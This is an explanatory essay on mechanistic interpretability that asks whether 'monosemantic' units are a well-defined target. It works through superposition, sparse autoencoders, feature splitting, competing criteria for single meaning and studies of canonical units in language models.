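# Whether monosemanticity is a coherent goal for neural network decomposition

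## Neurons, features and the search for units with one meaning

When researchers divide a neural network into parts, they call a part monosemantic (having one meaning) if it responds to one thing, such as Korean text or the front of a car, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The distinction matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers by taking it apart. Researchers have to investigate these computations because nobody writes them by hand. Training produces them by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good.

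The number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of a network, so no one can search or list them all. If the network divides into pieces that can be understood one at a time, the task becomes long but feasible. This is why researchers look for pieces with one meaning each.

### Neurons, directions and circuits

An artificial neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer of 512 neurons yields 512 activations, which can be pictured as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this activation space represents a weighted mix of neurons, and a direction along an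 axis represents a single neuron.

ReLU gives some reason to look at the axes first. It acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the axes from all other directions and makes training more likely to align features with them. (A feature here is a property that the network is supposed to represent, whether or not anyone has found it.) Other parts of a network have no such special axes. One example is the residual stream in a transformer, the design behind current language models. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. One could rotate this space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the model would produce the same outputs.

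In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found that many had a plain meaning. Some respond to curves at a particular angle, others to dog heads. They also traced circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars, and its incoming weights make it respond more strongly to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

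The neuron that the researchers label 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it as much as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a subtle visual quality that all three share. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

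Neurons with several meanings also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. An analyst cannot consider those one by one, so a circuit diagram made of such neurons explains very little.

### Three features in two dimensions

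The usual explanation for why training would produce a neuron like that is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A case small enough to check by hand shows how this can work.

Take a layer with two neurons, and three features, A, B and C, that are worth representing. Give each feature a direction of length one, 120 degrees from the other two:

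$$A = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad B = (0.5,\ -0.87), \qquad C = (-1,\ 0)$$

When A alone is present at full strength, the two activations are 0.5 and 0.87. To recover the features, a later layer multiplies the activations by each direction and adds the products. For A this gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1 up to rounding. For B and for C it gives −0.5. These unwanted values are called interference, and they arise because the directions overlap. ReLU turns both into zero, so the readout is exactly right.

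| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

(The two neurons have no ReLU of their own in this example, so they can go negative.)

The readout makes errors when features coincide. With A and B together, it picks out the right features but at half strength, and with all three, the arrows cancel. But if each feature independently appears on 5 percent of inputs, exactly one is present on about 13.5 percent of inputs and two or more on only about 0.7 percent. These occasional errors can easily do less harm than being unable to represent the third feature at all.

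Neuron 1 has a value of 0.5 for both A and B. If A is Korean text and B is HTTP requests, an analyst who collects the inputs that make neuron 1 positive will find both kinds of text and no common theme. The two features are still fully distinct in this layer, but they don't lie along the neuron axes.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress artificial data through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Each feature in the data was usually absent. Without the final ReLU, a network kept only the most important features, one per dimension. With ReLU, the result depended on how rare the features were. Given five features and two dimensions, the network kept two features when they were common, four when each was absent 80 percent of the time, and all five at 90 percent.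 The four formed two pairs of opposite arrows, and the five formed a pentagon. For three equally rare and equally important features, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The experiment shows that superposition occurs in toy networks, but the researchers who ran it thought it very unclear how far the findings carry over to real ones. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8; if it fires for two unrelated features, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore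 favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, an analyst has to look for directions instead of neurons, and for more directions than there are neurons. One generally cannot recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one. Sparse autoencoders rely on this being possible when almost all the numbers in the long list are zero.

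A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network, which an analyst trains on recorded activations of the first while the first stays fixed. It has two layers. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each of $F$ units:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

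The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation vector as a weighted sum of $F$ directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, one per unit, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

The units are called latents. Much of the literature, including the papers by Bricken and Templeton, calls them features, but that name assumes that a latent matches something the network itself represents, which needs evidence. The analyst chooses the number $F$, called the dictionary size.

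Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity term penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength, which favors rebuilding each input from a few latents. Each strength is multiplied by the length of the latent's decoder direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The analyst also chooses the constant $\lambda$, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

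Researchers usually report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on an input. For a language model, the count is per token (a word or piece of a word). Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The largest SAE had the highest share of latents that never fired, about 65 percent in a sample of ten million tokens.

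In the two-neuron example, an SAE with three latents can separate the features perfectly as long as they appear one at a time. Its encoder and decoder both use the directions A, B and C, and each input activates only the correct latent. The example specifies three features, but in a real network nobody knows how many there are, or whether there is a definite number. A larger dictionary tends to replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, an effect known as feature splitting.

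A transcoder has the same two-layer form and the same kind of sparsity penalty as an SAE, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to predict the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input. It therefore approximates a step of the network's computation instead of redescribing the network's state at one point, as an SAE does.

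### How single meaning became the goal

The goal of finding units with one meaning predates the tools now used to pursue it. In 2020 Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. They called a feature "pure" if it responds to a single underlying variable, and hoped that someone would either "unfold" a network so that its polysemantic neurons became pure features or train networks without polysemantic neurons. They labelled the claim speculative and compared it to the three claims Theodor Schwann made when he launched cell theory in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

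Aiming for one feature per unit requires a definition of a feature, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions in *Toy Models*. The first was any function of the input. This is too broad because it doesn't distinguish "cat" and "car", which look like features, from "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two. The second was a property that humans understand, but a network that predicts protein structure might rely on some chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed yet. The definition they worked with was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this was slightly circular and warned against settling on a definition too early.

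If a feature is defined as whatever would get its own neuron in some larger network, then defining a monosemantic neuron as one that represents a single feature is circular. Calling a neuron monosemantic becomes a claim about that larger network, which nobody has built. The definition also leaves open how large the network must be. If ever larger networks kept dedicating neurons to ever narrower properties, the definition would not pick out a fixed list of features.

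*Towards Monosemanticity* introduced a working method of searching for units with one meaning in 2023. Bricken and colleagues took a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs on eight billion of its activation vectors, with sizes ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail and argued that its typical latent was interpretable and more nearly monosemantic than the neurons. They took no position on whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that the appearance of similar features in different models pointed to the former.

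*Scaling Monosemanticity* showed in 2024 that this approach could work on a model that people actually used, which had been in doubt. One latent found in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to abstract matters such as sarcasm or errors in code, and turning latents up or down by hand changed the model's output in fitting ways. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of latents was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents captured the computations the model performs.

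Work from 2026 has complicated the earlier consensus that neurons were the wrong place to look for units with one meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they held all but about 200 neurons at their average activations, the model's preference for the correct verb remained almost as strong. Circuits made of SAE latents were no sparser. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together.

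In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their latents are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most models, these copies account for about half of all latent activity or more. Neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder latents. Over the full range of activations, however, neurons scored clearly worse, with several unrelated clusters of triggers appearing at lower activation levels. Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can therefore depend on the activation threshold the analyst chooses.

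Automated interpretability scores, the usual metric, don't resolve this. They measure how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires, and *Toy Models* had left open what should count as one thing in such a description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a latent with five unrelated triggers can score highly if the description lists all five. A high score therefore shows that the latent can be described, but not how many meanings it has. It remains open whether "one meaning per unit" is a well-defined target and whether trained networks have units that could meet it.

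## What "monosemantic" is taken to mean

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes at least five grounds on which researchers call a unit monosemantic. They may do so because the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role in the network's computation, or resists splitting into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so researchers can agree about everything a unit does and still disagree about whether it is monosemantic.

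Coherence requires that the inputs that make the unit fire share a theme. To check this, an analyst picks a threshold, collects the inputs that push the unit's activation above it, and looks for a common theme. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which studies the image-and-text model CLIP, uses a language model to judge coherence from a list of concepts with relevance scores. The language model rates how strongly the concepts point to one theme, from 1 for unrelated concepts to 5 for a single unambiguous meaning.

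To be a reliable detector, a unit must fire on nearly all inputs where some concept is present and on almost none where it is absent. If a unit fires on half of all Korean text and on nothing else, the inputs that activate it are coherent, but it is a poor detector of Korean because it misses the other half.

A unit has a short description if a brief sentence lets a reader predict when the unit will fire on new inputs. The sentence can be of any kind.

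A unit has a single causal role if later layers use its activation as one quantity, so that changing the activation alters the rest of the computation in one systematic way. A unit could detect a concept perfectly and still have no causal role if no later layer uses its activation. Finally, a unit is indivisible if no set of narrower units could replace it.

### Cases where the criteria disagree

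Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a loop counter. Suppose a network repeats an operation several times while processing a single token, and one direction holds the number of rounds left. This direction has one simple function, but the inputs on which its value is three might include an arithmetic problem, a sentence with nested clauses and a question about a family tree, which have nothing in common that a reader could see in the text. The description "rounds left" is short, but it only helps someone who already knows the algorithm.

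The loop counter is hypothetical. Smith mentions that researchers seem to have found units for "nth item in a list", but a model writes a list one token at a time, so the position is visible in its input. The argument for taking the pure case seriously is that ruling it out would require the very strong claim that transformers can perform only shallow computations within one pass.

A second case involves entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with its visible state. Entropy rises when a gas warms up, and also when two different gases mix. Suppose a network that monitors a physical system has a direction for the system's estimated entropy. A researcher who has never studied thermodynamics might see the direction respond both to warming and to mixing at a constant temperature, and conclude that it is polysemantic, while a physicist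 would recognize both as increases in entropy.

This case also makes it easy to excuse a messy unit, since anyone can suppose that an undiscovered concept unites its triggers. Looking harder at the triggers won't settle whether one does. How later layers use the unit's value is better evidence. If they use it in the same way whether warming or mixing produced it, for instance to estimate how much useful work the system can still do, that supports the physicist's reading.

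A unit that fires whenever the text mentions Tuesday or the colour red would have a short, accurate description, but that description would name two unrelated things. Automated tests may not check such a description at all. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* considers a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90 percent chance of containing neither, in which case it cannot test any account of what makes the unit fire.

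Whether a set of inputs is coherent can also depend on the kind of property the analyst considers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) discusses a neuron that fires for both "lender" and "riverside". Standard metrics count this as two unrelated concepts compressed into one neuron, but the neuron may just be detecting the word "bank". Its inputs would then be coherent in spelling but not in meaning.

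A unit that fires on all dogs and nothing else looks much better. Its inputs are coherent, it detects them reliably, one word describes it, and it may well have a single causal role. But one could replace it with a separate unit for each breed.

| Unit | Coherent inputs | Detects one concept | Short description | One causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop counter | No | None in the input | Only in terms of the algorithm | Yes |
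| Entropy | Only to someone who has the concept | Yes | Only to someone who has the concept | Yes |
| "Tuesday or red" | No | No, it detects two | Yes | Depends on the network |
| "Dog" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

The table omits indivisibility because all four units fail a literal reading of it. "Dog" splits into breeds, the loop counter into one unit per count, and entropy into one unit per range of values.

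### Interpretability, linearity and superposition

Some papers use "monosemantic" to mean easy for people to understand. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) describes monosemantic representations as "highly interpretable". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly defines a feature as any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. It adds that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept. On this definition, a loop counter is not a feature, however much the network relies on it.

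*Physics Steering* (2025), which studies a model trained on physics data, distinguishes having one meaning from matching a human concept. It points out that a model could learn a monosemantic feature from complex correlations that match no human concept, and that there is less reason than usual to expect a match in a physics model. The distinction seems right. People look for units with one meaning because they expect such units to be easier to understand. If "monosemantic" just means "easy to understand", this expectation is true by definition and no experiment can test it.

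Smith distinguishes the monosemanticity assumption from the linear representation hypothesis, which is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The weak form of the hypothesis covers some or many features, and the strong form covers all or nearly all of them. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. The monosemanticity assumption is the further claim that every variable a network represents has a single meaning in a good description of the model. Smith also describes these variables as interpretable in isolation, but that is an additional requirement. The loop counter has one meaning, but working it out requires studying the rest of the algorithm.

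Either claim could hold without the other. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as an angle, with the seven days spaced around a circle in a plane. The plane represents one meaningful variable, but no single direction does. Conversely, a network could store everything as directions, many of which mean nothing to a person. When researchers evaluate SAEs by ranking latents on how interpretable their triggering inputs look, they assume monosemanticity as well as linearity, as Smith points out. Such a ranking would probably put a latent that correctly counts loop iterations near the bottom.

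In a third usage, "monosemantic" means free of superposition. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), on language models for clinical neuroscience, writes the activations as $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{a}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ lists the strengths of the features and the columns of $W$ are their directions. It calls the representation monosemantic when $W$ is the identity matrix, so that each neuron carries exactly one feature.

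This is a reasonable condition on neurons, but in general it is not the same as having a single meaning. In the earlier example with two neurons and three features, the directions A, B and C overlap, yet each stands for one feature. If two features lie at right angles, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), there is no superposition, but neuron 1 still has a value of 0.71 for both.

Too much overlap does cause a problem, because it can leave several ways to write the same activations as a sum of units. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, argue that a unit can have a unique interpretation only if an analyst can tell it apart from other units and their combinations. Extending a classical result, they prove that this is possible when

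$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K - 1}$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two units and $K$ is the largest number of units active at once. (They measure overlap in a way that takes the network's actual activations into account.) By the ordinary measure, the overlap in the three-feature example is 0.5. That is below the limit of 1 for one active feature but above the limit of 1/3 for two. And indeed A and B together give the activations (1, 0), which is also what C gives at a strength of −1.

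Hu and colleagues found that units that met this condition better also tended to have clearer and more consistent meanings. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a unit has a single meaning, however, since a unit for "Tuesday or red" could be easy to tell apart from every other unit. They also compared their units with HowNet, a database in which experts break concepts into basic components of meaning. A few units matched a whole component, but more often several units from different layers together represented one. Units can therefore be easy to tell apart without matching human concepts one to one.

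### One causally relevant variable

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the apparent disagreement about the word arises because the criteria serve different purposes. Some provide evidence, though never conclusive, that a unit has one meaning. Others describe properties that make a unit convenient for human readers. Only two conditions define having a single meaning: the unit must map onto a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

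Coherent inputs and reliable detection are most naturally seen as evidence of monosemanticity, and a short description as a convenience. The hard cases support this. The loop counter and the entropy direction each carry one variable, although their inputs may look incoherent. "Tuesday or red" has a short description whether or not the network treats it as one thing.

Work on causal inference supports the claim that the evidence is inconclusive. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a description which predicts when a unit fires establishes only a correlation, and that such descriptions can score highly even on random structure. Experiments that change the unit's activation provide stronger evidence, because they show an effect on the output for the prompts tested, but in their view even this doesn't determine the unit's meaning precisely. For example, if sentiment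 and topic always change together in the available text, no amount of that text will show whether a unit represents sentiment, topic or both. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

Deciding what counts as a single variable is harder. Suppose a network predicts parking fines in a town where parking is illegal on Tuesdays and beside red kerbs. If the later layers depend only on whether parking is illegal, a unit that fires on "Tuesday or red" carries one variable, "parking is illegal here". In another network, which uses Tuesdays for one prediction and the colour red for another, a unit with the same firing pattern would have two meanings. The causal criterion handles both cases well, whereas a criterion based only on inputs could not distinguish them.

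More awkwardly, the two constitutive conditions also classify the on-off neuron from Bricken and colleagues as monosemantic, even though it fires for two unrelated features. The next layer receives only "on" or "off", and when the neuron is on, that layer divides its prediction evenly between two next words, one for each feature. Nothing later in the network distinguishes the two features. The neuron therefore seems to carry exactly one causally relevant variable, "one of these two features is present", and its two states can't be split any further.

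One could accept this verdict and say that the network really has merged the two features. Requiring a variable to have a single cause as well as a single use would avoid the verdict, but it would also rule out the parking unit, since Tuesdays and red kerbs reach it by separate routes. The difference between the two cases seems to lie outside the networks. A larger network would predict words better if it kept the two features apart, but it would gain nothing by separating the two reasons parking is illegal. The intuition that the neuron has two meanings thus depends on a comparison with a better network, much like the definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues adopted. A criterion that refers only to the actual computation cannot capture that intuition.

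A single variable also need not have a single meaning. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend distinguishing the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal component that does the representing, from its content, which is what the component represents. The causal criterion picks out a single vehicle but doesn't settle whether its content is, for instance, cats or cat-shaped things. That depends on what gives a representation its content. If content must concern something outside the system, as Williams and colleagues assume, then the loop counter has none. This may not matter much to someone trying to follow a computation, since "rounds left" is what they need to know.

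### Relativity to grain

The second constitutive condition refers to a "chosen" grain, and an early attempt to measure monosemanticity shows how much depends on the choice. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) scores a neuron by dividing its activation on the feature that excites it most by the sum of its activations on all features. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score of neuron $i$ is

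$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\ h_i(F_j))}$$

where $h_i(F_j)$ is the neuron's activation when feature $j$ alone is present at unit strength. A score above 0.999 counts as monosemantic.

By this measure, a unit that fires with strength 1 on any dog scores 1 if the list of features contains "dog", but 1/10 if the list contains ten breeds instead. This causes no difficulty in a toy model, because the experimenters decide what the features are. For a language model, somebody has to choose the list, so *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* defines monosemanticity only for a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail.

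Whether a unit is monosemantic can depend on what we want to explain and still be a matter of fact. Suppose a network can tell dogs from cats and can also name a dog's breed, with ten breeds equally common. One "dog" unit may explain how the network tells dogs from cats as well as ten breed units do. But it is nearly useless for explaining how the network names breeds, because knowing that the unit is active still leaves a one-in-ten guess. The "dog" unit can therefore be monosemantic relative to the first explanation but not the second. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is a poor unit for either explanation.

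A coarse grain of description would work well for explaining how a network detects that a picture contains some object. But an analyst who can choose the grain after looking at the unit can make almost any unit count as monosemantic. A claim that a unit is monosemantic is therefore incomplete unless it states the grain and the behaviour to explain, and it is more convincing if the analyst fixed both in advance.

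Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts, but accepts that one unit can be more monosemantic than another. A definition relative to grain is compatible with all of this. Williams and colleagues go further, questioning the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They note that neuroscientists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and that neither level is more real than the other. In their view, researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. If they are right, it is not a defect that SAEs of different sizes produce units of different breadth.

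If monosemanticity is relative to grain, a unit can still be monosemantic relative to a particular explanation. But there is then no single list of monosemantic units that a good enough method would find, unless the network itself limits how fine the grain can usefully be. For example, if a network recognises dogs but never treats one breed differently from another, splitting its "dog" unit into breeds would not improve the explanation of anything it does. How far the critics are right depends on whether real networks contain units like that, or whether splitting nearly always reveals some further difference that the network uses.

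## Whether every unit can be split further

The "dog" unit seems to have one meaning, but one could replace it with ten units for ten breeds. Critics of monosemanticity generalise this into an argument that the goal doesn't determine how to divide a network:

1. Concepts nest. Every greyhound is a dog and every dog is an animal, while greyhounds divide further into racing greyhounds, retired racing greyhounds and so on.
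2. Nothing in the concepts themselves makes one of these levels the right one.
3. A set of units can therefore meet the standard of one concept per unit at any level.
4. So the standard does not fix a set of units.

People tend to prefer a middle level and say "dog", but a network need not share that preference.

Concepts also combine, which raises the same problem. Smith imagines a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An analyst could describe it with six units, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". All nine have a clear meaning, but listing them doesn't show that the network represents colour separately from shape.

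Splitting units too far defeats the purpose of splitting them. Smith cites Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious*, whose hero remembers everything and invents a separate name for every number. The names are precise, but they don't show how the numbers relate. An SAE could do something similar by giving every data point its own latent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) notes in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct all activations perfectly and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The accuracy and sparsity that SAE training rewards therefore aren't enough to make a set of units good.

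The argument shows that meaning alone doesn't determine a set of units. But the units are supposed to describe a particular network, and facts about that network might determine which set to use. The third premise also implies that the levels are mutually exclusive, although one set of units could include both "dog" and "greyhound". The argument's strength depends on what analysts find when they try to split the units of real networks.

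### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues saw splitting when they trained SAEs of increasing size on their one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three base64 latents, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The tokenizer would merge two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token should not be followed by another digit. The digit latent therefore raises the probability of digits much less than the letter latent does. The third latent followed no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The split between letters and digits explains predictions that a single base64 latent could not, so it is a real improvement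 by the causal standard of the previous section.

Other splits went much further. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A latent for "the" in writing about machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, whereas a coarser latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words like "denominator" more likely. Latents at one size could both divide and merge to form the latents at the next, so the splits didn't form a tree.

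Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, using too small a dictionary is a mild problem, because the analyst still gets a coarse version of the right units. But they also allowed that some features might be continuous, in which case it might make no sense to ask for the correct number of features.

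Splitting does not by itself show that the network contains the finer features. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a finer dictionary may simply have a lower training loss. It describes a toy distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

Continuous features are a likely source of such splits. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, compare them with features that are either on or off. One latent can reconstruct an on-off feature and a second adds nothing, so training should assign further latents to rarer features. But when they trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as the latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, and it levelled off only after dozens. In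 a simulation where the most common feature behaved similarly, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. However, the SAEs did not divide the shape like this when the points in a toy dataset also varied in their distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues could not say which case real networks resemble.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 look like an example of the first case. SAE latents divide the full circle of angles into narrow ranges, much as the neurons do. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) used a method whose units are blocks of several directions, not single directions, and found one block that covered curves at every angle. The paper calls the many separate curve latents an artifact of the SAE. An angle can always be divided again, so splits of this kind have no natural end, but they are little evidence of how many parts the network has.

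### Stitching dictionaries together

The most systematic study of splitting is *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025). It defines a set of units as canonical if the set is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units can be split into smaller ones). Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

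To test this hope, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The smallest had 768 latents, and each of the others had twice as many as the last, up to 98,304. Over this range, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44.

They then compared dictionaries by "stitching", or moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the stitched SAE is probably representing the same thing twice. Testing every combination would take far too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a latent novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was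 below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3, and that SAE's error is much higher on text where the "make sure" latent fires. Adding all the novel latents from the 1,536-latent SAE cut the smallest SAE's error by almost 10 percent. Reconstruction latents had to replace their counterparts rather than be added alongside them, which usually reduced the number of latents active at once. By adding novel latents and swapping the rest, Leask and colleagues could move step by step from one dictionary to the next. The same procedure worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google, though with a similarity threshold of 0.4.

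The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. This isn't very surprising, and some larger dictionary could still be complete. The reconstruction latents are more of a problem for canonical units, because some of them resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once. Such a latent seems to combine simpler ones, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active latent than for two.

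### What "Einstein" is made of

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in a large dictionary have parts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and described each direction as a sum of about four of them on average. These sums accounted for 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

A latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

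Leask and colleagues tested whether such decompositions make sense in general. They gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. However, the four wrong options were random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

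The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE, the meta-SAE reconstructed the large dictionary almost as well. This is good evidence that large dictionaries reuse directions that also appear in small ones.

It's less clear that a latent such as "Einstein" is just a sum of coarser ones. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so a network that can tell the two apart must represent something else about them. Whatever is specific to Einstein could lie in the 45 percent of the variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained on average. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 latents, too few to represent what is unique to each one. The network could store Einstein as a single item whose direction lies close to those of other scientists. An experiment on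 decoder directions cannot rule this out, because it doesn't test how later layers use them.

Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to yield canonical units, but say they don't know whether such units exist. They advise analysts to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. Two SAEs of the same size shared 94 percent of their latents by the 0.7 threshold, so the results don't mean that SAE latents are arbitrary. The latents vary mainly in how fine-grained they are, which the analyst sets by choosing the dictionary size.

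### Units that persist as dictionaries grow

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that networks have indivisible features, starting from a theorem. Suppose a dictionary of features describes a network's activations exactly, with at most $K$ features active on any input. Suppose also that the features occur in all combinations and at freely varying strengths, and that their directions don't overlap too much. Then no other dictionary of this kind can describe the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active units, and any dictionary with fewer units in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once.

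Smith's coloured shapes illustrate the condition about strengths. If "blue" and "square" are each either fully on or off, every blue square produces the same activations, so one "blue square" direction can replace the two. The dictionary with nine units is then exact and sparser than the one with six. But if the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, the activations for blue squares spread out over a plane, while a single direction covers only a line, so no dictionary sparser than the one with six units is exact. Which dictionary is better depends on how the network represents colour and shape, so we can't tell from the concepts alone.

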